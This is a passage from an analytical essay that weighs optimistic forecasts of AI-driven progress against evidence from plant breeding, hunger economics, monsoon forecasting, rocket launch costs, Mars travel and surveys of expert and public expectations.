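Here i measures how selective the breeder is, r is the correlation between a plant's predicted and true genetic value, D is the spread in genetic value among the candidates, and L is the number of years before the best offspring become parents. The table assumes that D is 4% of yield and that the breeder starts by keeping the best 5% of candidates.

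| Breeding programme | i | r | L (years) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.06 | 0.7 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 50 times as many candidates | 3.37 | 0.7 | 5 | 1.9% |
| Perfect prediction | 2.06 | 1 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Less accurate prediction from DNA, shorter cycle | 2.06 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Perfect prediction, one-year cycle | 2.06 | 1 | 1 | 8.3% |

Shortening the breeding cycle helps most, even if selection becomes somewhat less accurate. Borlaug grew two generations of wheat a year by moving seed between northern Mexico and the highlands further south. In 2018 Amy Watson and colleagues reported growing up to six generations a year under lamps lit for 22 hours a day. Breeders can also predict a young plant's value from its DNA and cross it before measuring its yield. American dairy breeders began choosing bulls by DNA around 2009. They no longer had to wait years for the bulls'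 daughters to give milk, and the rate of genetic gain in milk production rose by 50 to 100%.

Better AI would mainly raise the accuracy r, and high accuracy makes it safer to breed quickly without field trials. The best case in the table is about seven times as fast as the starting point. That pace could not last, because strong selection uses up the variation in D, and at 8.3% a year corn would reach its photosynthetic limit in under 20 years.

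AI models are improving at the prediction step. In 2025 Jingjing Zhai and colleagues published a model trained on the DNA of 16 flowering plants that can flag mutations that are likely to be harmful, including in species where researchers have few measurements. Another 2025 paper, by Jacob Washburn and colleagues, describes a contest to predict corn yields for a season whose results the entrants had not seen. The winners combined machine learning with ordinary breeding statistics. So far, the gains are in prediction accuracy, and farmers would notice them only in varieties that come out of later trials.

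If breeders know which gene to change, gene editing lets them change it directly in a good variety, instead of crossing in a new version and spending years removing unwanted genes that came with it. In May 2025 India announced two gene-edited rice varieties, and government scientists reported that one yielded 19% more than its parent and ripened up to 20 days sooner. Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops dispute the trial data. England opened a simpler approval route for some edited plants in November 2025.

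Breeders rarely know which gene to change to raise yield. The seed company Corteva and its predecessors tested about 1,670 genes in field-grown corn between 2000 and 2018 and confirmed useful effects for at least 22, or 1.3%. If AI raised the success rate to 13%, breeders would find ten times as many useful genes in each season of trials, but the season would be no shorter.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency is a leading cause of preventable blindness in children. IRRI says the research began in 1982 under Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg. They first got rice to produce beta-carotene in 1999 and published the result in 2000, according to *Golden Rice*, an Arizona State University history.

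Scientific problems caused some of the delay to Golden Rice, which people often cite as an invention that regulation and protest held back. The first version made too little beta-carotene to be much use. In 2005, researchers at the company Syngenta reported a version with up to 23 times as much, and breeders later had to replace one line because it yielded less than ordinary rice. AI could plausibly have shortened this part of the work.

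The Philippines issued a permit for commercial planting of Golden Rice in July 2021, 22 years after the first success in the laboratory. ANU's *Opening pathways to transformative change* (2026) describes how growers began planting in seven provinces and the project added the rice to school meals and emergency rations. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered PhilRice, the government's rice institute, to stop. Greenpeace and the farmers' network Masipag had brought the case. According to Ramos, in *Why do environmentalists oppose genetically modified Golden Rice?*, they argued that the government had not properly assessed the risks and that organic farmers could lose their certificates. The ruling also stopped an insect-resistant eggplant, and Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the US government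 warned the country could lose its progress on both crops. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which had not decided the case by April 2026.

A newer GM rice, rich in iron and zinc, has moved faster. PhilRice applied in October 2025 to grow it and received a permit on April 27, 2026 (PhilRice, 2026). Masipag opposes this rice too, arguing in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, which new seeds do not fix. The review took only about six months, but the work before an application is still long. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), published by ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, describes an event where a speaker put the full safety assessment of such a crop at 10 to 14 years.

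### Who is hungry, and why

Masipag's point about poverty has force, because the world already grows enough food for everyone. Yet about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the population, went hungry in 2025, according to UN figures in UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). That share has fallen every year since 2022, when it was 8.6%. For the first time, Africa has more hungry people (309 million) than Asia (292 million). The UN's chief food economist expects 510 to 520 million people to be hungry in 2030, depending on how long the crisis around the Strait of Hormuz keeps energy and fertiliser expensive.

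The UN and its partners separately count people facing acute hunger, which threatens lives or livelihoods in the short term. In 2025, 266 million people in 47 countries faced acute hunger, and two-thirds of them lived in ten of those countries (Mishra, 2026, *Two-thirds of global hunger concentrated in 10 conflict-hit countries*). Caribbean Net Roundup gives the main causes.

| Main cause of acute hunger, 2025 | Countries | People affected (millions) | Share |
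|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 19 | 147.4 | 56% |
| Extreme weather | 16 | 87.5 | 33% |
| Economic shocks | 12 | 29.8 | 11% |

The outlook has since worsened. UN agencies expect hunger to deepen in 16 places by May 2027, and conflict is a cause in 12 of them (Schoenthaler, 2026, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*). Aid to the five countries in most danger fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025.

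The economist Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) how people can starve where there is food. Sen argued that whether people starve depends on their entitlement, meaning the food they can lawfully get by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it as aid. If the price of rice doubles and a labourer's wage stays the same, the labourer's family can buy half as much, even if the shops are full. Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. By Sen's figures, Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up prices, and rural labourers could no longer afford rice.

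Historians have questioned those figures. Cormac Ó Gráda, for example, argues that the 1943 shortage was worse than officials admitted. But Sen's argument allows supply to matter, since a poor harvest is one of the things that can raise prices or put farm workers out of work. It also fits the two famines confirmed in 2025, in Gaza and parts of Sudan, where war cut people off from food.

More money could help many people where aid workers can reach them. The World Food Programme plans to help 91 million people in 2027 for just over $12 billion, according to allAfrica's *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026). That is about $130 each. At that rate, helping all 266 million would cost about $35 billion a year, though helping people in some war zones would cost more.

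### What higher yields would do

Higher yields can still reduce hunger by making food cheaper. UN News reports that processing, transport and trade account for 70 to 75% of what consumers pay for food. If AI halved the cost of growing food and farmers passed on the whole saving, shop prices would fall by 12 to 15%. A healthy diet costs an average of $4.28 a day, adjusted for local prices. If all farm produce were free, this diet would still cost about $3, which is roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Families who buy plain grain would save a larger share, because it needs less processing.

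Evenson and Gollin found that farmers benefited from the Green Revolution only where their costs fell by more than their prices. Suppose a new seed raises the harvest by 20% and the price drops by 25%. A farmer who plants it takes in 10% less revenue than before, and is worse off unless the seed also cuts costs. A farmer who cannot get it takes in 25% less. Many of the world's hungry are small farmers, so the effect on hunger depends heavily on who gets the seed.

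African farmers harvest about two tonnes of corn per hectare, less than a fifth of the American average, largely because they use little fertiliser, irrigation or improved seed. They could double their yields with existing methods if they could afford fertiliser, get it delivered and sell the extra grain.

Rising incomes would solve much of this. The "dream scenario" in *Machines of Loving Grace* is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology, which would raise incomes sixfold in a decade. But Amodei is unsure that AI can bring this about, because economies are very complex and depend on what people will accept. Corruption makes the problem harder. The first Green Revolution gives some support to the hope because it raised incomes substantially, though this took decades.

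Crops can also be bred to survive bad weather. IRRI and its partners bred rice that can survive about two weeks under water, and Indian farmers began planting it around 2009. Kyle Emerick and colleagues gave seed to randomly chosen farmers in Odisha. These farmers lost less in floods. They also used more fertiliser and planted more of their land, because a flood was less likely to wipe out their investment.

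### Monsoon forecasts by text message

Better weather forecasts reduce the same risk without new seed. Farmers who sow too early can lose their seedlings in a dry spell, and those who sow too late lose part of the season. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry told about 38 million farmers in 13 states when the monsoon was forecast to start, two to four weeks ahead, according to Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India*.

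Agri Times (2026) reports that the system combined two AI weather models, from Google and the European weather centre, with 125 years of Indian rainfall records. That year the rains arrived early in the south and then stalled for about three weeks, and the forecasts correctly predicted the pause. Google's researchers had published their model in July 2024, and millions of people were using forecasts based on it less than a year later. A new wheat variety would have taken about ten times as long. The forecasts could spread so fast because they needed no factory, seed or clinic, and the farmers already had phones.

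The effect on harvests is less certain. In government phone surveys in two states, 31 to 52% of farmers said the forecasts had changed their decisions, mostly about when to prepare the land and sow. Innovation Commission (2025) reviews randomised trials of various weather forecasts, and four of the trials found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. If each of the 38 million farmers gained only $5, the total would be $190 million, but most of those trials tested other kinds of forecast in other places.

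The closest trial, in the Indian state of Telangana, gave farmers a seasonal forecast of the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead. Tests on 50 years of past weather suggest the forecast is right about 73% of the time, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials. Farmers planted less land if they were told the rain would come later than they had expected, and spent more on seed and fertiliser if they were told it would come earlier. Both responses are sensible, but a forecast that is wrong about one year in four will sometimes cost a farmer money. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* quotes the plant scientist Arun Shanker's warning that "a bad early onset call can mean seedling mortality" and the cost of sowing again.

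Precision Development and its partners sent the 2025 forecasts to randomly chosen areas of Odisha, so comparing those areas with the others could show how much the forecasts changed farmers' incomes. The researchers are already working with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria on similar forecasts.

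## Space travel and the cost of reaching orbit

Sending one more kilogram to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, cost an average of $3,868 in 2025, whereas sending a monsoon forecast to one more farmer costs almost nothing. Rockets are a useful test of the optimists' hopes because progress surged in the 1960s, stalled for about two decades and then resumed, while the physics stayed the same.

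### Sixty-five years of launch costs

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) estimates the cost of 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. In 2024 dollars, the average cost per kilogram fell from $87,023 in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s, or roughly 12% a year. It stayed near that level until the early 1990s and has since fallen by about 5% a year. A trend line fitted to the whole period, including the plateau, falls by only 2.9% a year, which is close to the slow rate of improvement in electric motors.

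These averages hide large differences between rockets. The first four rows of the table, converted to 2024 dollars, come from *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018) by the NASA engineer Harry Jones. The last two use recent figures for the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket.

| Rocket | First flight | Dollars per kilogram | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 1967 | 6,500 | One launch, without development |
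| Space Shuttle | 1981 | 77,000 | The whole programme, with development |
| Falcon 9, 2018 | 2010 | 3,400 | List price, maximum payload |
| Falcon Heavy, 2018 | 2018 | 1,800 | List price, maximum payload |
| Falcon 9, 2026 | 2010 | about 4,000 | List price, payload when the booster returns |
| Falcon 9, 2026 | 2010 | about 800 | SpaceX's reported cost, same payload |

The 2018 price for the Falcon 9 is too low because it assumes a payload of about 23 tonnes. The rocket can lift that much only if SpaceX throws away the booster (the first stage), according to the company's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). When the booster returns, the rocket lifts about 17.5 tonnes. The comparison is also unfair to the Shuttle, which carried astronauts and a large cabin as well as cargo. For deliveries to the International Space Station, where the Falcon 9 needs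 a separate capsule, Harry Jones finds a fourfold saving rather than a twentyfold one.

### Lower costs without lower prices

The last two rows of the table differ fivefold because SpaceX keeps most of what it saves. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026) gives a list price of $74 million and a reported internal cost of $15 million. The price was about $54 million in 2013, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, customers pay about as much as they did then, before SpaceX had reused a booster.

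SpaceX has little reason to charge less. About 79% of Falcon 9 missions in 2026 carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service, and the company has told at least seven other companies that the rocket has no space until 2028 or 2029. Its competitors are struggling to launch. Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on a launch pad in May, and United Launch Alliance (ULA) has not flown its Vulcan since February.

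Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes research by Kim, who found that the price NASA paid per kilogram to launch its science missions rose by about 2.8% a year after inflation. The median over the period was $120,000 per kilogram. This figure is high partly because Kim divides the launch price by the weight of the spacecraft, which may use little of the rocket's capacity, and because many of these missions go far beyond low orbit. The trend did not change significantly after a new launch company entered the market in 2016.

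### Why costs stopped falling, and what restarted them

After the Apollo Moon landings, the United States retired the Saturn V and built the Shuttle, which its designers expected to be cheap because most of it was reusable. But technicians spent months inspecting and repairing each orbiter, and the Shuttle averaged fewer than five flights a year. Launch operations employed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 government staff, however often the Shuttle flew. NASA once estimated the cost at $3 billion a year for four flights, or $750 million each. If nearly all of that cost was fixed, 24 flights a year would have cost little more than $125 million each.

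Expensive launches had led customers to build expensive satellites, so they did not press for lower launch prices. If a satellite costs $500 million, a rocket that is $20 million cheaper but 5 percentage points more likely to fail is a bad deal, since the extra risk costs $25 million on average. Engineers also spent heavily to make each satellite as light and capable as possible, which made its owner even less willing to try a new rocket.

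The way the US government bought rockets made matters worse. Under "cost-plus" contracts, it paid a company's costs plus a fee, so the company gained little from being efficient. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their launch businesses into ULA, leaving the government with one main supplier. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) models a possible benefit of the merger, that a company making every launch gains experience faster.

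The average cost of reaching orbit had begun to fall again before SpaceX existed. Commercial satellite owners cared more about cost than Cold War governments had, and cheap Soviet-designed rockets became available to them. Terzi and Nicoli find that since 1995, the average has fallen more because payloads moved to cheaper rockets than because of improvements within each rocket family. Across the whole period, the average fell by 21.2% for each doubling of cumulative payload, close to the typical figure in Wright's law, but within a single family it fell by only about 6%. A country that wants its own rocket for security reasons gives up much of this saving.

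From 2006 NASA tried a different way of buying launches, offering SpaceX and others fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones and leaving the design to them. NASA's own cost model predicted that developing the Falcon 9 would cost $1,383 million under traditional contracts, but SpaceX did it for an estimated $443 million. Harry Jones attributes the savings to a smaller workforce, in-house manufacturing and a simple design with nine identical engines on the booster. These savings came before rocket reuse, which by Jones's account had not yet cut costs in 2018.

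SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. By March 2026 it had made about 650 orbital launches, more than 540 of them with a used booster, and had reflown one booster 34 times. If a booster costs $30 million to build, that cost is $3 million per flight over ten flights and less than $1 million over 35, so most of the saving comes from the first ten. After that, the biggest remaining cost is often the upper stage, which SpaceX still loses on every flight.

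Reusing rockets pays off only if there is enough to launch, and Starlink supplied that demand. SpaceX launched the Falcon 9 more than 165 times in 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, the world's yearly payload to orbit has grown 31% a year since 2020, up from 4% a year between 2000 and 2019.

### Airliners that stopped getting faster

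Aircraft also stopped getting faster. The DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900, an improvement of 4.5% a year. New airliners still cruise at about 900. If the earlier trend had continued, they would now fly at about 20,000 kilometres an hour, more than two-thirds of the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Engineers knew how to build faster airliners. Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,100 kilometres an hour from 1976, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The United States had also banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban supports Amodei's complaint about regulation, but it did not cover the Atlantic, and even there only two airlines flew Concorde regularly. Fourteen Concordes entered service, and the last retired in 2003.

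The extra speed was also worth less to passengers than it seems. If a traveller spends seven hours in the air and four getting to and through airports, halving the flight time only shortens the whole journey from 11 hours to 7.5. Airlines bought aircraft that used less fuel instead of faster ones, and fares fell.

### What the rocket equation allows

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. The Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the governing equation in 1903:

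Δv = v·ln(m0/m1).

Here Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, v is the speed of its exhaust, m0 is its mass before the engines fire and m1 is its mass afterwards. Reaching low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With exhaust at 3.5 kilometres per second, ln(m0/m1) is 2.69, so m0/m1 is 14.7. The rocket reaches orbit with 6.8% of its lift-off mass, and the other 93% has to be propellant.

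Tanks, engines and payload all have to fit into that 6.8%. Dropping an empty first stage helps, because the remaining engines no longer have to accelerate it. The table assumes that each stage of a two-stage rocket provides half the Δv, and gives the structure's mass as a share of the rocket's mass when that stage ignites.

| Design | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Structure | Payload, as a share of lift-off mass |
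|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 3.5 | 6% | 0.8% |
| Two stages | 3.5 | 6% | 4.0% |
| Two stages, lighter materials | 3.5 | 5% | 4.5% |
| Two stages, better engines | 3.7 | 6% | 4.9% |
| Two stages, both improvements | 3.7 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Structure with no weight at all | 3.5 | 0% | 6.8% |

Better materials and engines would raise the payload of a two-stage rocket by perhaps a third, and even a weightless structure would not double it. The energy in the propellant limits a chemical engine's exhaust speed. Hydrogen and oxygen reach about 4.5 kilometres per second but need bulky, insulated tanks. In tests decades ago, engineers got above 5 kilometres per second with a mixture of lithium, fluorine and hydrogen, which is far too toxic and corrosive for routine use. Electric engines have much faster exhaust, but their thrust is too weak to lift a rocket off the ground.

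The rocket equation limits how much a rocket can carry, but it doesn't prevent launches from becoming much cheaper. Propellant for SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, costs about $1 million a flight, or about $10 per kilogram for a 100-tonne payload. The average cost of reaching orbit could in principle fall more than a hundredfold without new propellants, if companies recovered every part of the rocket and flew it again with little work in between. But each kilogram of heat shield needed to recover the upper stage means one kilogram less cargo, which is one reason Starship is so large.

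### Starship's test flights

SpaceX designed both stages of Starship to return to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch them. The rocket first flew in April 2023, and the current version made its first flight in May 2026. Starship had made three more flights by mid-November.

| Flight | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | July 24, 2026 | Released 20 satellites without reaching orbit; the booster hit the sea hard |
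| 14 | September 28, 2026 | First orbit; released 26 satellites; controllers cut the test short |
| 15 | November 13–14, 2026 | Released 26 satellites; the tower caught the upper stage for the first time |

SpaceX builds a rocket, flies it, fixes what failed and flies again. It stopped the first attempt at flight 13 on July 16, just after the engines ignited, then worked on the engines and launched eight days later (Spaceflight Now, *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight*, 2026). The booster's landing burn then appeared to fail, and the booster exploded on the water (Cameron and Kovac, *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, 2026). Flight 14, described in Kite's *SpaceX achieves orbit with Starship Flight 14 before cutting test mission short* (2026), followed 66 days later, and the next flight came 46 days after that.

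On flight 15 the upper stage spent about 22 and a half hours in space, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages, but it sent the booster into the sea for safety reasons. Boyle (2026) notes in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* that the tower had caught boosters on three earlier flights. All three were older versions, so a new design can require engineers to relearn something they could already do.

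This method is fast, but few companies could afford it. SpaceX spent $3.0 billion on Starship research and development in 2025 and flew the rocket five times, or about $600 million per flight.

Forecasts of Starship's costs have been poor. In 2016 Musk predicted $10 a pound ($22 a kilogram) by 2025. Terzi and Nicoli expect the average cost for all rockets to fall to $1,600 a kilogram by 2030 and $300 by 2040, but that assumes the unusually steep decline since 2010 continues. If costs instead fell at the long-run rate of 21.2% per doubling of cumulative payload, and cumulative payload grew 6.5-fold by 2040, the average would be about $2,000 a kilogram that year.

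### Returning to the Moon

NASA's Artemis programme sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The next mission, Artemis III, was going to land there, but in February NASA changed it to a test in Earth orbit, where the crew will practise docking with landers built by SpaceX and Blue Origin. Aerospace America (2026) reports in *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* that the mission is on track for mid-2027, though NASA has not set a firm date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*).

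NASA now aims to land on the Moon in 2028, four years later than the target it announced in 2019. Beckinger's *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (2026) describes efforts to speed up development of the two candidate landers. NASA will wait for test results before choosing between them, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

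Starship reaches orbit with too little propellant to go on to the Moon, so other Starships have to refuel it in orbit. SpaceX had not tried this by flight 15. Reuters reports that the NASA contract involves dozens of refuelling flights and tests. At one flight every 46 days, two dozen flights would take about three years, so SpaceX has to fly much more often to meet the 2028 date.

China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 without refuelling in orbit. One Long March 10 rocket will launch the crew's capsule and another the lander, and the two will meet near the Moon. Engineers tested a prototype lander on the ground in August 2025. In February 2026 they tested the capsule's escape system during a flight of a shortened Long March 10, whose booster then made a controlled splashdown. Chinese companies are also trying to cut launch costs by reusing boosters, as SpaceX does with the Falcon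 9. Two new rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit in December 2025, but both boosters crashed while trying to land.

### Mars and the human body

Earth takes 365 days to go around the Sun and Mars takes 687, so the two planets return to the same relative positions every

1 ÷ (1/365 − 1/687) = 779 days,

or about 26 months. A spacecraft can reach Mars with a reasonable amount of propellant only during a few weeks in each of these cycles. One window falls in late 2026, before Starship is ready to use it, and the next comes around the end of 2028. A decade contains only four or five.

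At the pace of its latest flights, SpaceX could test Starship about 17 times between one Mars launch window and the next. If a Mars lander crashes, its engineers can redesign it in a month, but they then have to wait for the next window. Sending ten landers at once would help, since each could try a different design, but engineers couldn't use the results from one to improve the others. The journey usually takes six to nine months. Because of the rocket equation, going faster requires disproportionately more propellant.

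A crew going to Mars would normally be away for two and a half to three years, because they would have to wait there for the planets to line up again. An instrument that travelled with NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts of radiation a day. At that rate, a crew would receive roughly 660 millisieverts in a year of travelling there and back, which is more than the 600 NASA allows over an astronaut's whole career. Researchers are unsure how much cancer this kind of radiation causes, because few people have had large doses of it.

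Weightlessness is another danger. Astronauts who do not exercise enough can lose more than 1% of the bone in their hips each month. The longest single spaceflight lasted 437 days, less than half the length of a Mars mission, and nobody has lived in Martian gravity, which is 38% as strong as Earth's. Finding out what three years away from Earth does to people takes at least three years. AI might design better shielding or a spinning spacecraft that imitates gravity, but doctors would still have to wait to see how crews fared.

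### Where AI could help

Sending robots instead of people would avoid the medical questions, and robots do not need food or a return trip. Robots on Mars need to make their own decisions because a signal from Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. In December 2025 Anthropic's Claude planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover, covering about 450 metres in all, and engineers checked the plans in simulation before sending them. In October 2026 Aerospace America reported on a paper that found that the first autonomous mission-planning system to run on another planet had made its rover more productive. Autonomous robots are the strongest case for AI in space, though they do little for people who want to live there.

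Software can also design hardware. In 2024 the company LEAP 71 successfully test-fired a small rocket engine that its software had designed. The design was ready to manufacture less than two weeks after the company settled the specifications, though making and testing the engine took longer. The software applied engineering rules that people had written, so it was not a learning system, and the engine had less than 1/400 of the thrust of a Starship engine. But the project shows how short the design stage can become. Suppose engineers spend 20 of the 46 days between Starship flights finding faults and changing the design. If AI made that work instant, SpaceX could fly every 26 days, or 1.8 times as often.

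Software has already helped cut launch costs, since a Falcon 9 booster can land and be reused only because its computer recalculates the best path as it falls. Simulation could save more by finding faults before a flight. But engineers have to check simulations against real flights, especially for heat shields and landing burns, where small differences in heating or fuel flow can destroy the vehicle.

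AI may affect launch costs most through demand. SpaceX wants to put up to a million satellites in orbit as data centres for AI, starting as early as 2028. Flying so often would spread its fixed costs over many more launches. But Reuters quotes satellite executives who expect those plans to leave little room for other companies. SpaceX's own costs could therefore fall steeply without lowering the prices other companies pay.

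## What experts and the public forecast

In August 2026, 91% of the Anthropic employees who answered a company survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked both groups mostly the same questions in *The AI expectations gap*. The groups largely agree about what AI can do now but differ over how quickly it will improve.

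According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary, the survey covered 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and 1,334 employees from every department. The adults could answer "don't know", and the published percentages exclude the 12 to 21% who did, depending on the question. In a repeat survey of 7,613 adults in late September, the 39% figure rose to 44%. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof earlier that month, which may have changed some minds.

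The question covers only technical ability, whether or not anyone uses it. A single discovery would imply little about the pace of science. Nobel committees award three science prizes a year, so a tenfold speed-up would mean about 30 Nobel-level discoveries a year.

Answers about people's own jobs are easier to convert into speed-ups. On average, American workers expect AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, and Anthropic staff expect 75%. By Amdahl's law, those shares allow speed-ups of at most 1.4 times and 4 times. Both averages are below the 90% needed for a tenfold speed-up, and few of these employees work in biology or materials.

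Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model. The public's median answers imply that the American economy will grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the staff's imply 17.1%. These rates are roughly two and seven times the normal rate of about 2.5%.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel in April and May that expected much slower progress (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Most of the panel's superforecasters are called that because they ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

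The panel considered an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years starts when a similar system exists, which he thinks could be one to two years away. Disagreement about when the system will arrive could therefore matter more than any disagreement about how much it would speed up progress.

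Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a "technology of the century", and another 35% that it would rank higher. Electricity did not raise America's long-run growth rate, so a forecaster can expect AI to be as important as electricity and still expect no acceleration in overall economic growth.

In June and July 2026 the panel forecast health and income directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. At those rates, deaths would fall by about 1.5% a year with slow progress and about 6% a year, nearly four times as fast,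 with rapid progress.

The experts expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. The 16-year gain in the rapid case is 2.7 times the gain in the slow case, but only 1.2 times the 13 years that Americans gained between 1946 and 2023, an equally long period.

### Hassabis, Novartis and the Genesis Mission

Demis Hassabis, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said in an April 2025 television interview that AI might help to end all disease "within the next decade or so". There are about 7,000 known rare diseases, and about 95% of them have no approved treatment. At 50 new drugs a year, each for a different disease, treating all the diseases that lack one would take about 133 years. Doing so in ten years would require roughly a 13-fold speed-up, and a treatment usually isn't a cure.

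Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, disputed such predictions in a Financial Times report of November 23, 2026, according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026). He expects AI to cut average drug development time from 12 years to 8, but thinks even that will take a decade. *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026) reports that he also hopes the success rate of drugs entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%.

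With the shorter development time, each drug would be developed 1.5 times as fast. If a company kept the same number of projects running, it would finish 1.5 times as many each year. The share that succeeded would also be 1.5 times as large, so the company would produce 2.25 times as many new drugs. Narasimhan runs a drug company and sits on Anthropic's board, so he has a stake in both industries.

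His forecast is close to what drug companies report so far. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), leading companies say AI has cut the time needed to create molecules and get them into trials by up to half. If that stage takes 4 of the 12 years, halving it makes the whole process only 1.2 times as fast.

The US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, also has a modest goal. It gives scientists AI systems linked to the national laboratories' computers and data. The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. If productivity doubled at a steady rate over ten years and the number of researchers stayed the same, they would make as much progress as in about 14 years at the old pace.

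| Forecast or target | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|
| Hassabis: an end to disease in about ten years | 13 times, by the rough count above |
| Amodei: 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | 5 to 20 times |
| OpenAI: 25 years of science in 5 | 5 times |
| Expert panel: deaths from three infectious diseases, with rapid AI | 3.9 times the decline with slow AI |
| Expert panel: American life expectancy, with rapid AI | 2.7 times the gain with slow AI |
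| Expert panel: growth of rich economies in 2050, with rapid AI | 2.5 times the recent rate |
| Genesis Mission: research productivity doubles in a decade | 2 times, at the end of the decade |
| Narasimhan: drugs take 8 years instead of 12 | 1.5 times |

The heads of AI companies forecast the fastest progress. Amodei repeated his claim of a century of progress in a decade on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, as 赵 reports. A financial interest is a reason to check how similar forecasts have turned out, though it doesn't make a forecast wrong.

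### Nuclear power, solar power and the genome

In a 1954 speech, Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter", live far longer and know famine only as history. Americans now live about nine years longer than they did then, but nuclear electricity became more expensive, and for decades forecasters greatly underestimated its cost.

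Experts underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from models used to study climate policy. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, but the actual cost was about $20. Extending the long-run fall in module prices, about 10% a year, would have given a closer estimate of $35.

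In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared cost forecasts for several energy technologies with the real costs in 2019. Simple models based on past costs came closer than experts did, though both usually underestimated how far costs would fall. So the past trend is a sensible starting point, and a forecast of a sudden tenfold break from it needs strong evidence.

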